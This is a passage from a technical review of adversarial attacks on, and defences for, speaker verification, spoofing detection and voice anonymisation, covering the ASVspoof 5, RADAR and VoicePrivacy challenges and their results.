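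Smoothing changes the input and leaves the model as it is. A filter replaces each value in a recording's spectrum with one computed from it and its neighbours, to try to remove the small, precise changes an attack makes. If three neighbouring values are 3, 9 and 3, a mean filter replaces the 9 with 5 and a median filter replaces it with 3.

Wu, Liu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the 2019 attack, tried both defences on two spoofing detectors in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV* (2020). The table gives the share of recordings that each detector classified correctly.

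| Recordings | SENet, normal training | SENet, adversarial training | VGG, normal training | VGG, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 99.97% | 99.75% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Attacked | 48.32% | 92.40% | 37.06% | 98.60% |
| Attacked, then median filter | 82.00% | 93.74% | 92.72% | 98.96% |
| Attacked, then mean filter | 82.39% | 93.76% | 93.95% | 99.24% |
| Attacked, then Gaussian filter | 78.93% | 83.72% | 84.39% | 87.22% |

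Das and colleagues credit the recovery in accuracy from 48.32% to 93.76% to adversarial training. Adversarial training alone reached 92.40%, and the mean filter added the other 1.36 points. The same generators produced the fakes in the training and test data, which helps explain the nearly perfect accuracy without an attack.

Wu, Liu and colleagues state that they assume the attacker does not know about the filter, and their smoothing results depend on this assumption. They do not specify whether they computed new attacks against the retrained detectors or reused the old ones. The experiment therefore shows that smoothing can disrupt an attack designed for an undefended model, but not that it would stop an attacker who had accounted for the filter.

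### When the attacker knows about the defence

There was already reason to doubt smoothing. In 2017 He and colleagues had computed attacks on an image model with the smoothing filter included. The attacks succeeded on every image, and against the filter size that had worked best as a defence, they needed slightly smaller perturbations on average than against an undefended model. Chen and colleagues also ran FakeBob directly against a system with smoothing. The attack took more effort but still worked.

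Some speech researchers then adopted stricter tests. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) at Johns Hopkins University used only adaptive attacks, because other attacks "overestimate the efficacy of the defenses". The main task in their tests was to identify which of 40 speakers was talking. They worked with funding from a US defence research programme on deception of AI systems.

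One defence used an autoencoder, a network that compresses the speech features and rebuilds them, ideally without the perturbation. Under one attack, accuracy was 2.3% without a defence. The autoencoder raised it to 71.4% when the attacker could only approximate how the autoencoder worked. When the attacker had full access to it, accuracy fell to 22.3%, so most of the improvement depended on the attacker's limited knowledge.

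Adversarial training on larger perturbations also reduced accuracy on normal speech. A model trained on small perturbations kept 97.2% accuracy on normal speech and 90.3% under an attack of the same size, but only 19.8% when the perturbation limit was ten times larger. Training on the larger perturbations raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 39.2% but cut accuracy on normal speech to 70.9%, which Joshi and colleagues call unacceptable.

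Several of the FakeBob researchers made a broader comparison in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2022). They observed that earlier defences for speaker recognition had been tested against only a few attacks, none of them adaptive. They tested 22 ways of transforming the input, including smoothing, filtering and compression, and most became ineffective once the attacker took them into account. Some forms of audio compression remained effective, but the researchers suspected this was because their attack approximated the compression badly.

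They also combined some transformations with adversarial training. The table gives speaker recognition accuracy under adaptive attacks. The white-box attack takes 100 steps. The Kenansville attack uses signal processing instead of a model's gradients.

| Defence | No attack | White-box attack | FakeBob | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% |
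| The same, with mean smoothing | 93.59% | 43.12% | 83.55% | 0.03% |
| The same, with median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% |
| The same, with random noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% |
| The same, with feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% |

Adversarial training still gave real protection against informed attackers, but it did nothing against Kenansville, an attack unlike those in its training data. Adding a smoothing filter made the white-box results about ten percentage points worse, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues had found that the same kinds of filter helped slightly. The attacker's knowledge is a likely reason for the reversal, although Wu, Liu and colleagues also filtered the spectrum rather than the sound wave and used models with a different task.

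The best defence, feature compression, merges similar frames of speech in a partly random way, so the attacker can't predict its exact effect. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues tuned the white-box attack further, the advantage of adding feature compression to adversarial training shrank to about 14 percentage points, though the attack took about 100 times as much computation.

### Cleaning and detecting adversarial speech

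Later researchers looked for defences that would not require retraining the verifier. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) divides these defences into purification, which tries to remove the perturbation, and detection, which tries to reject the recording.

Smoothing is a simple kind of purification. More complex versions rebuild the recording with a generative model trained on genuine speech. The best defence in the Johns Hopkins tests added random noise and regenerated the audio with a neural vocoder. With it, average accuracy across the attacks was 93%, compared with 52% without a defence. An attacker can partly cancel out random noise by averaging over many samples of it, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues got past noise defences this way. Joshi and colleagues do not list this method among their adaptive attacks, so the 93% figure may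 be too high.

One early detector, trained on examples of known attacks, could not recognise adversarial speech generated by algorithms missing from its training data. Spoofing detectors had already shown the same weakness against unknown attacks.

Other detectors need no examples of attacks. They process the recording, for instance by resynthesising it with a vocoder, and compare the verifier's scores before and after. Genuine speech should score about the same both times, but an adversarial recording's score should change a lot because the processing disturbs the precise perturbation it depends on. Wu, Kang and colleagues consider resynthesis the state of the art, but do not discuss how well it detects attacks designed to keep the score stable. Another proposal compares the verifier with a second model that attackers cannot access, so it depends on keeping that model secret.

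Zesheng Chen's *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) considered how attackers might respond to a detector. The FakeBob attack spreads faint noise over the whole recording. The noise is easiest to detect at high frequencies during pauses, when genuine speech has almost no energy. Chen's detector therefore measures high-frequency energy throughout the recording and uses the lowest value. In tests, it flagged no genuine recordings and missed at most 0.053% of attacks.

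An attacker who knew this could use less noise, but that made the attack weaker and easier to disrupt. The attacker could also leave the quietest moment untouched, so Chen measured the second-quietest moment instead, which again separated the two kinds of recording. An attacker who learned of that change could presumably adapt again, and Chen expects the contest to continue as long as each side can find out what the other is doing.

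## ASVspoof 5 and the arrival of adversarial attacks in the main benchmark

The fifth ASVspoof challenge, held in the summer of 2024, was the first to include adversarial attacks. The organisers also replaced the studio recordings of earlier editions, changed the scoring and allowed teams to use large pretrained models. Wang, Delgado and colleagues describe the challenge in three papers titled *ASVspoof 5*: a summary of the results (2024), a description of the database (2026) and a longer evaluation (2026).

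### Audiobook readers instead of studio speech

Most earlier ASVspoof speech came from studio-quality recordings of about 100 people. Attackers rarely have such clean recordings of a victim, and detectors trained on clean speech may look more reliable than they are. The genuine speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from LibriVox, free audiobooks that volunteers record at home on their own equipment. The organisers chose 1,922 speakers: 400 for training, 785 for development and 737 for the final test. The test contains 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones.

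After other researchers showed that detectors had exploited the length of silences in the 2019 data, the organisers checked the new recordings for similar unintended clues. The database paper lists five possible giveaways: the highest peak in the sound wave, the total length, the average energy, and the length of the silence at each end. Some generators, for example, always scale their output to the same peak. The organisers gave every test recording the same peak, trimmed the silences by random amounts and cut the recordings to random lengths between 4 and 10 seconds. Afterwards, genuine and spoofed recordings were almost indistinguishable on all five measures. They left the training data uncorrected to encourage teams to build detectors that ignore such clues.

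### Practising on stand-ins

Specialists in speech synthesis supplied most of the attacks. The training data contains eight attacks, the development data another eight, and the test data 16.

For the development and test attacks, the specialists could upload trial recordings to a website that ran one speaker verifier and three spoofing detectors. The site returned error rates, and the specialists could adjust their generators and try again. The verifier and detectors were stand-ins for the systems the challenge teams would build, and were trained separately from them. The organisers assumed that real attackers can't access a defender's system but can practise on open-source software.

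Three of the five contributors who used the stand-ins raised their error rates, but the organisers describe use of the site as "modest". Developers usually tune a generator to sound good, and it isn't obvious how to change one so that a detector makes more mistakes. Many of the attacks are therefore probably closer to ordinary speech synthesis than to determined attempts to evade detection.

Nine of the 16 test attacks use text-to-speech or voice conversion alone. The other seven are adversarial and also apply filters to the generated speech. The Malafide filter is meant to make a spoofing detector accept fake speech as genuine, and the Malacopula filter is meant to make a speaker verifier accept it as the target's voice. Three attacks use Malafide, three use Malacopula and one uses both. The table shows how the filters affected the equal error rates of the organisers' baseline systems.

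| Speech generator | Filter | System under attack | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech (ZMM-TTS) | Malafide | AASIST detector | 16.4% | 50.0% |
| Text-to-speech (ZMM-TTS) | Malafide | RawNet2 detector | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Text-to-speech (ToucanTTS) | Malacopula | Speaker verifier | 27.5% | 37.1% |
| Voice conversion (in-house) | Malacopula | Speaker verifier | 15.8% | 34.7% |
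| Voice conversion (DiffVC) | Malacopula | Speaker verifier | 10.0% | 29.3% |

The organisers optimised Malafide against AASIST, but it degraded RawNet2 just as much. The two detectors share part of their design, so this result is limited evidence of how well the attack works on unfamiliar detectors.

An attack on a bank would have to fool both a detector and a verifier, and a change that helps it fool one can make the other harder to fool. Malafide made the ZMM-TTS speech harder to detect but lowered the verifier's equal error rate on it from 44.6% to 34.3%. With both filters, the equal error rates were 42.9% for the AASIST detector and 41.1% for the verifier.

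*Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) states that its filter preserves speech quality and the speaker's voice, but the ASVspoof 5 data suggest otherwise. The organisers ran a program that predicts how natural a recording would sound to listeners. Its ratings alone separated genuine speech from each adversarial attack with equal error rates between 0.8% and 13%, so a person would probably notice something wrong with many of these recordings. *Malacopula* (2024) acknowledges that its filter reduces quality and that detectors can catch the results under controlled conditions.

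Across all 16 attacks, the quality predictor had an equal error rate of 26.6%, lower than either baseline detector's. It was no better than guessing on the most natural neural speech, but the organisers think combining it with a conventional detector could help.

### Closed and open conditions

ASVspoof 5 added an open condition, which the organisers had proposed after the 2021 challenge. It let teams building detectors use outside data and pretrained models as long as these did not overlap with the test speakers or recordings. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the data provided, so that differences in results would reflect their methods.

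Overlap between the test speakers and pretraining data was hard to avoid because developers of pretrained speech models also use LibriVox. The organisers removed test speakers who appear in LibriSpeech, a popular audiobook dataset, so that teams could use models trained on it. They prohibited models trained on the much larger Libri-Light, which includes some of the test speakers. They acknowledge that real attackers and defenders may well use the same public data.

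### The cost of each error

Each condition had two tasks. In one, teams built a spoofing detector, and in the other, a joint system that also verified the speaker.

For detectors, the organisers replaced equal error rate with a detection cost, using the same assumptions as the imaginary bank in their work on the tandem cost. Rejecting genuine speech costs 1, accepting a fake costs 10, and 5% of recordings are fake. If D_rej is the share of genuine speech the detector rejects and D_acc is the share of fakes it accepts, the average cost per recording is

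1 × 0.95 × D_rej + 10 × 0.05 × D_acc = 0.95 × D_rej + 0.5 × D_acc

A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 0.5. Dividing by that figure gives

cost = 1.9 × D_rej + D_acc

A detector that rejects 5% of genuine speech and accepts 10% of fakes has a detection cost of 1.9 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.195. The weight of 1.9 is 19/10, because genuine speech is 19 times as common as fakes and accepting a fake counts as ten times as bad as rejecting genuine speech. A detector with a cost of 1 is no better than having no detector.

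With a weight this close to 1, the new measure ranks the leading systems in almost the same order as equal error rate. The weight depends heavily on the assumed share of fakes and would be 99.9 if one recording in 1,000 were fake.

A joint system faces three kinds of caller. The organisers assumed that 94.05% are the right customer, 0.95% are ordinary impostors and 5% are spoofing attackers, and that accepting either kind of impostor costs 10. Let J_rej be the share of customers the system rejects, J_imp the share of ordinary impostors it accepts, and J_spoof the share of spoofed recordings it accepts. The average cost is

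0.9405 × J_rej + 0.095 × J_imp + 0.5 × J_spoof

Accepting everybody costs 0.595, and dividing by that gives

cost = 1.58 × J_rej + 0.16 × J_imp + 0.84 × J_spoof

A system that rejects 5% of customers and accepts 5% of ordinary impostors and 10% of spoofed recordings has a cost of about 0.17. Unlike the tandem cost, this measure uses only the system's final decision, so it works for any design.

In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025) explain the decision rule behind it. The system should accept a caller only if the expected cost of accepting is lower than that of rejecting. With the challenge's costs, the probability that the caller is the genuine customer has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. They directly minimised this cost when training the part of the system that combines a detector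 and a verifier, and reached 0.196 on ASVspoof 5. Seven open-condition entries had done better in 2024, although they call their result state of the art.

### Good scores, wrong threshold

The official ranking again used each system's lowest cost over all possible thresholds, but the organisers also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. A fixed threshold is fair only if scores have a definite meaning. A calibrated score is the logarithm of the probability of the audio if it were genuine divided by its probability if it were fake. Under the challenge's assumptions, the cost is lowest when a system accepts recordings whose ratio is above 1/1.9, which corresponds to a score above −0.64.

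The table gives the leading open-condition detectors.

| Team | Equal error rate | Lowest possible cost | Cost at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 (1st) | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 (2nd) | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 (3rd) | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T23 (4th) | 4.16% | 0.112 | 1.000 |
| T43 (5th) | 4.04% | 0.115 | 0.573 |

T45's scores were all between 0 and 1, above the −0.64 threshold, so the system accepted every recording, including all the fakes, and its cost was exactly 1. Fifteen of the 34 open-condition results were no better than accepting everything.

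The teams had not broken any rules, because the organisers encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them. T45's problem was easy to fix. Its scores looked like probabilities, and the formula log(y ÷ (1 − y)) converts a probability y into the right kind of score. A recording with a score of 0.2 then gets −1.39, and the system rejects it. Wang and colleagues show in the evaluation paper that this conversion greatly reduced T45's cost at fixed thresholds. It does not affect the ranking, because the scores stay in the same order.

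The organisers consider calibration an easier problem than telling real speech from fake, and for T45 it was. But calibration on known attacks may not hold for new ones. T27 had calibrated its scores, yet its detection cost at the fixed threshold was still almost 50% higher than at its best threshold. The organisers say future editions may rank teams by a measure that depends on calibration.

### Results

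Fifty-three teams took part by the evaluation paper's count. The table compares the lowest possible costs.

| Task | Best baseline | Best closed entry | Best open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing detector | 0.711 | 0.244 | 0.075 |
| Joint system | 0.574 | 0.281 | 0.076 |

The baseline detectors had performed well on earlier ASVspoof data, but their equal error rates on ASVspoof 5 were 29.1% and 36.0%. Pretrained models made the biggest difference. The top five detectors in the open condition all used one, either wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Team T47 used none and had a detection cost of 0.266 in both conditions, which ranked second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

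MaryTTS was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition. This toolkit, which joins fragments of speech, had also produced S10, the attack most detectors missed in 2015. It was the most effective attack on the organisers' speaker verifier too, raising the equal error rate from 5.2% to 49.8%. Two recent neural systems that can copy a voice without further training were the easiest to detect.

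The training data probably explain much of this. All eight training attacks were neural text-to-speech systems with the same type of vocoder, and MaryTTS uses no vocoder. Teams could check their detectors on a simpler fragment-joining system in the development data, but the rules of the closed condition did not let them train on it. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest, with a cost of 0.33, was a ready-made version of YourTTS, a voice-cloning system that anyone can download.

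Malafide made fakes substantially harder to detect in the closed condition. Malacopula had a smaller effect on detectors, as one would expect from its purpose, but it raised the typical cost of the better joint systems by more than 0.1. The top closed-condition detector did better against two of the attacks that used Malacopula than against their unfiltered versions, perhaps because a filter designed to fool one model can leave traces that another detects. Pretrained models greatly narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks, but adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect.

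Compression was another problem. The organisers processed some of the genuine and spoofed test recordings with formats such as mp3 and with Encodec, a neural codec that uses one network to compress speech and another to rebuild it. On the Encodec recordings, the best closed-condition detector had a cost of 0.35 and the second best 0.55. The top three open-condition systems had costs below 0.2.

### The same detectors on other data

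The organisers then asked the five leading open-condition teams to run their detectors on older datasets. All but the winner, T45, agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. The table gives equal error rates.

| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
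| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

The attacks from 2015 and 2019 were older and mostly less sophisticated, so their difficulty can't explain the higher error rates. The 2019 winner had achieved an error rate of 0.22% on that year's data after training on matching speech. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors adapt too closely to particular datasets.

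There has been progress, though: in 2022, the best detector tested on In-the-Wild's celebrity deepfakes had an error rate of 33.9%.

The organisers also trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 datasets. The best combination was ASVspoof 5 with the 2015 data, which gave an average error rate of 11%. Rates on individual datasets ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%, with the highest on Codecfake, a collection of speech made with neural codecs. The rate on In-the-Wild was 2%, lower than for any of the four challenge systems. A detector that does well on In-the-Wild may therefore still do poorly on newer kinds of fake.

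### Attackers who could not respond

The attackers in ASVspoof 5 finished their work before any defending team submitted an entry. ASVspoof (2024) opened the competition website on 12 June 2024 and let each team submit up to four times a day and see its results on part of the test data. Each team then made one final submission between 21 and 24 July. The defenders therefore had more than five weeks to adjust to the attacks without the attackers being able to respond.

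Malafide targeted AASIST, while the leading open-condition detectors used quite different pretrained models. They may have resisted it partly because attacks on one model don't always work on another. Panariello and colleagues had earlier found that joint systems whose detectors used pretrained models were more robust than others to white-box attacks. The leading detectors may therefore also have some resistance to direct attacks, but the challenge did not test whether an attacker could optimise a filter against the winning entry.

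ASVspoof 5 is still a more demanding test than the earlier editions. In 2015, the organisers used existing speech generators unmodified. In 2024, some contributors tried to make theirs harder to detect, and seven attacks were explicitly designed for evasion. But the results measure resistance to attackers who practised on other systems, so they are not an adaptive evaluation.

The organisers have published the database but share the attack-generation protocols and the stand-in systems only on request, because of the risk of misuse. This makes it harder for outsiders to build new attacks under the same conditions.

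### What counts as spoofed speech?

Some participants questioned the organisers' decision to label real speech as genuine even after the neural codec Encodec has processed it. A neural codec rebuilds the sound wave much as a vocoder does and can leave similar traces. The organisers define speech as spoofed if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, or if an adversarial filter has altered such speech. A detector that only looks for signs of a neural network will therefore reject real people. Software that uses neural networks to clean up noisy speech could cause the same problem.

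Other researchers have treated codec-processed speech as fake. Many recent speech generators produce a codec's internal representation, which the codec's decoder turns into sound. *CodecFake+* (2025) therefore runs genuine speech through codecs and labels the results as fake for training, while leaving all its genuine examples unprocessed. This is an easy way to teach a detector what codec-based fakes sound like, but it also trains the detector to treat a compression method that people may use for ordinary calls as a sign of fakery.

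*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its training method applies codecs to both real and fake speech, keeps the original labels, and encourages the detector to treat the two versions of each recording alike. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) built an extension of ASVspoof 5 to compare the effects of different labels.

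The ASVspoof 5 definition makes more sense for most uses. A bank wants to know whether its customer is speaking, and a newsroom wants to know whether a politician said the words. Compression doesn't change either answer. Labelling codec-processed speech as fake may still be useful during training, as long as the test includes compressed genuine speech to measure how often the detector wrongly rejects it.

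### Tracing the generator

Source tracing tries to identify the tool that made a fake, or at least some of the tool's components. An investigator might want this information, which a "spoofed" label doesn't provide, because it could link several fakes to one source. The ASVspoof organisers hope source tracing will also push companies to make their speech generators harder to misuse.

Interspeech 2025 had a special session on tracing fake speech to the generator that made it. A tracing system has to handle generators that were not in its training data, so some researchers worked on recognising when a fake comes from an unknown generator. Others compared two fakes to decide whether the same generator made both, which can work without a list of known generators. Several groups tried to identify the type of neural codec used.

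### RADAR 2026

The RADAR challenge, prepared for the November 2026 APSIPA signal processing conference in Hanoi, focused on how audio is altered before it reaches a detector. Three of its organisers had also worked on ASVspoof 5. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 102,726 recordings in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten current text-to-speech systems, including products from OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Software then compressed the recordings, trimmed silences, or added music, sound effects and room echo, often making several of these changes in sequence.

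Teams could train on almost any public data. They practised on English recordings, then had eight days to submit results for the final test, knowing only that it covered four languages. About 20 teams completed the final test. The baseline, a pretrained model adapted using the 2019 ASVspoof data, had an equal error rate of 42.6%, compared with 5.1% for the best team. The team that led the practice round with 1.27% came second in the final with 5.67%, while another improved from 16.03% to 8.04% and rose from tenth place to third.

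The RADAR Challenge organisers went back to equal error rate as the main measure. The competition's website, *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations* (2026), explains that the measure is simple and widely used, and states that the organisers do not endorse performance claims based on the results.

RADAR also kept the original label on every processed recording, although Luong and colleagues acknowledge that heavy processing can make genuine speech resemble a fake. Another limitation is that half of the genuine speech came from Common Voice, a public collection that many teams may have used for training. The challenge included no adversarial attacks, and its software chose each recording's distortions at random rather than searching for a combination that would fool a detector.

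## The VoicePrivacy challenges and the attacker who knows the defence

Voice anonymisation reverses the usual roles. The defender is a speaker who wants to share a recording without revealing their identity, and the attacker uses speaker verification to identify them. A call centre might anonymise its customers' calls before sending them to an outside company for analysis.

The VoicePrivacy challenges, which began in 2020, compare software for anonymising voices. Their organisers include Nicholas Evans and Junichi Yamagishi, who had also helped start ASVspoof. ASVspoof tested detectors against attacks that others had prepared in advance, whereas VoicePrivacy soon adopted an attacker who has a copy of the defence and trains on its output.

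### Losing the voice and keeping the words

*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge series as a way to gather a new community to define the tasks and evaluation methods. In its chosen task, a user passes each recording through an anonymiser, which makes the speech sound like someone else, called the pseudo-speaker. The attacker has other recordings of known people and tries to work out whether one of them is the speaker in the anonymised recording.

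The organisers measure privacy by the attacker's equal error rate, so here a higher rate means better privacy, and at 50% the attacker is only guessing. An anonymiser that turned speech into noise would also reach 50%, so the organisers run speech recognition on the anonymised speech and count the word errors. Since 2024 they have also checked whether a model can still recognise the speaker's emotion.

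Most anonymisers are a form of voice conversion. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe a baseline that works in three steps:

1. **Separate.** One network extracts a sequence of vectors that represent the sounds being spoken. Other programs measure the pitch and compute an embedding of the speaker's voice.
2. **Replace.** The anonymiser searches a pool of other speakers for the 200 embeddings least like the original, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
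3. **Resynthesise.** A neural vocoder generates new speech from the original sounds and pitch, combined with the new embedding.

The weak point is the separation, because the sound vectors and the pitch both keep traces of the original voice, which the vocoder puts back into the new recording. Some anonymisers reduce the leak by replacing each sound vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which discards some of the detail that differs between speakers. Others transcribe the speech and synthesise new speech from the transcript. This removes nearly everything about the voice, including most of the emotion.

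### What each attacker knows

Before the first challenge, *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues, 2019) graded attackers by their knowledge of the defence. Champion's thesis *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) sets out the full scale. The last column gives the attacker's equal error rate in the 2020 edition, taken from *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

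| Attacker | Knowledge and method | Equal error rate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | compares original recordings | 3.29% |
| Ignorant | does not know that anyone has altered the speech | over 50% for many systems |
| Lazy-informed | has the anonymiser and applies it to the enrolment recordings | 33% to 43% for the best systems |
| Semi-informed | also retrains the verifier on anonymised speech | 16% to 26% for the best systems |
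| Informed | also knows which pseudo-speaker the anonymiser chose for each recording | not tested |

Many systems looked perfect against the ignorant attacker. But a verifier also fails on audio unlike its training data, so a high error rate may only reflect that mismatch. Retraining the verifier on anonymised speech removes this explanation. Champion argues that any remaining privacy is then more likely to come from the anonymiser than from a badly prepared attacker. The organisers likewise warned that tests against weak attackers can give users a false sense of protection.

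In the 2024 challenge, the semi-informed attacker anonymises 104,014 public recordings by 921 known speakers and trains a verifier on the results. Because the pseudo-voice carries no information about the real speaker, the verifier learns to rely on whatever remains of the original voice. The attacker then anonymises the target's enrolment recordings in the same way and compares them with the unidentified recording.

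Champion considers this the most realistic attacker. The informed one would have to know the random choice behind every single recording, which is impractical.

The organisers added the semi-informed attacker to the 2020 results after the evaluation, so the teams had not designed their systems to resist it. In 2022 it became the only attacker in the official scoring.

### Three editions

The 2020 edition drew 25 teams, and the organisers evaluated 16 systems without ranking them. In 2022 they added a requirement to preserve intonation, which they checked by comparing the pitch before and after anonymisation. In *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2022) also asked teams to protect naturalness and intelligibility. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 challenge* (Panariello, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2024) reports listening tests alongside the automatic scores.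 The two did not always agree, as speech with a low word error rate was not always easy for people to understand.

In the 2022 edition, the organisers also began setting several minimum error rates for the attacker and ranking the systems that met each one by how well they preserved the speech. This avoids weighing privacy against usefulness in a single score.

Forty teams registered for the 2024 challenge and 13 submitted 36 systems, more than double the participation of 2022. The organisers dropped the pitch comparison as unreliable and asked teams to preserve emotion instead. They also ruled out giving each speaker one consistent pseudo-voice, because that would let anyone link the speaker's recordings. Anonymisers had to use either a new pseudo-speaker for every recording or the same one for everybody.

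The table shows some of the results. The emotion score is the share of recordings that a model labels correctly, averaged over four emotions, so guessing would score 25%.

| System | Method | Attacker's equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| T8-1 | transcription, then text-to-speech | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |
| T8-5 | random choice between T8-1 and a voice converter | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
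| T10-2 | neural codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T9 | blend of several other speakers' speech | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

Six systems passed the highest threshold of 40%, but at least two of them, including T10-2, broke the challenge's rules. T8-1 hid the speaker almost completely and kept the words, but the emotion model recognised almost none of its sad recordings as sad.

T8-5's 41.3% error rate is an average over recordings, only some of which go through its voice converter. Systems that use that type of converter alone gave very little privacy, with error rates of around 10% or less. A speaker whose recording goes through the converter is presumably much easier to identify than the average suggests.

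All the privacy figures come from a small test in which 40 speakers read English audiobooks in clean conditions. Without anonymisation, the attacker's error rate was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, so the starting level of risk can differ greatly between groups of speakers.

### A challenge for attackers

The standard attacker retrains for each anonymiser but always uses the same network, settings and acoustic features. Nobody studies a particular anonymiser to find its weaknesses. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) acknowledges that real attackers can exploit any clue or resource they find, and invites teams to build stronger attacks.

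The organisers chose seven anonymisers: three baselines and four entries from 2024 that had passed the 40% threshold. Attackers received the anonymised speech, a description of each system and, where available, its software. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, report that 41 teams registered and 11 submitted 55 results in total.

The best attacks cut the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its previous value. One team had the strongest attack on six of the seven systems, using a pretrained speaker verification model that it adapted to the anonymised speech. The organisers concluded that they had overestimated the privacy of the best 2024 systems. The ranking of the systems also changed, so a user who had relied on the original ranking might have chosen the wrong system.

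The best anonymisers still kept the equal error rate above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. How much that helps depends on the number of suspects. Suppose an attacker knows that one of 1,000 people made a recording and has samples of all their voices. At an equal error rate of 25%, the attacker has a 75% chance of keeping the right person as a suspect, along with about 250 others. With only four suspects to start with, fewer than one wrong person would remain on average.

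One entry used an attacker trained only on text. It broke the rules by using an undeclared language model, but it suggests that a speaker's words can reveal their identity, which voice anonymisation cannot prevent because it has to preserve the words. The test may exaggerate this problem, since the speakers are reading audiobooks and the book can identify the reader.

The defenders in this contest could not respond to the attacks. The organisers' report on the 2024 edition recommends continuing in rounds, with separate teams developing and revising the defences and the attacks.

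### Rhythm, accent and the 2026 edition

Recent work has looked for clues to identity other than the sound of the voice. The organisers cite several 2025 studies in which the length of speech sounds, rhythm and other habits of speaking helped re-identify people after anonymisation. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) adds accent to these clues.

The fourth VoicePrivacy Challenge started in March 2026, with results due by the end of June. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues replace the standard attacker with a much stronger one in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. The new attacker is a model pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech, trained further on about 9,000 hours of converted voices, and then adapted to each anonymiser's output. The organisers had already run this attacker on their baselines.

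One baseline, B2, shifts the resonances of the voice with a simple formula and uses no neural network. The new attacker had an error rate of 4.7% on B2's output, compared with 3.9% on unprotected speech, so B2 provides hardly any privacy. The rate for B5, the most private baseline in 2024, was 21.3%, down from 34%. Part of that drop may be because the test now includes comparisons between men and women, which are easier for the attacker if the anonymiser leaves the speaker's gender audible.

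A new track covers French, Spanish, English and German. Comparing two of its baselines, BM2 and BM3, gives a direct indication of how much rhythm and intonation reveal about the speaker. Both transcribe the speech and resynthesise it, but BM2 keeps the original timing and an altered version of the pitch and loudness, while BM3 generates all three from the transcript.

| Average over four languages | Attacker's equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion score |
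|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 5.5% | 5.7% | 78.9% |
| BM2 (keeps timing and intonation) | 11.8% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| BM3 (generates them from the text) | 40.5% | 22.0% | 24.8% |

Leaving out the original timing and intonation more than tripled the attacker's error rate. It removed little more of the emotion, but only because BM2 had already lost most of it. Neither system is good enough for many uses, since both get more than a fifth of the words wrong.

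*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) uses adversarial examples in voice anonymization to protect the speaker. Like defences in speaker verification, this approach needs testing against adaptive attacks, in this case by an attacker who retrains on the perturbed speech.

### Why the informed attacker came early

ASVspoof's organisers had regarded a fully informed attacker as a flaw in earlier experiments, but VoicePrivacy's organisers call the semi-informed attacker "undeniably the most realistic to date". They use a worst-case standard, defining a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves.

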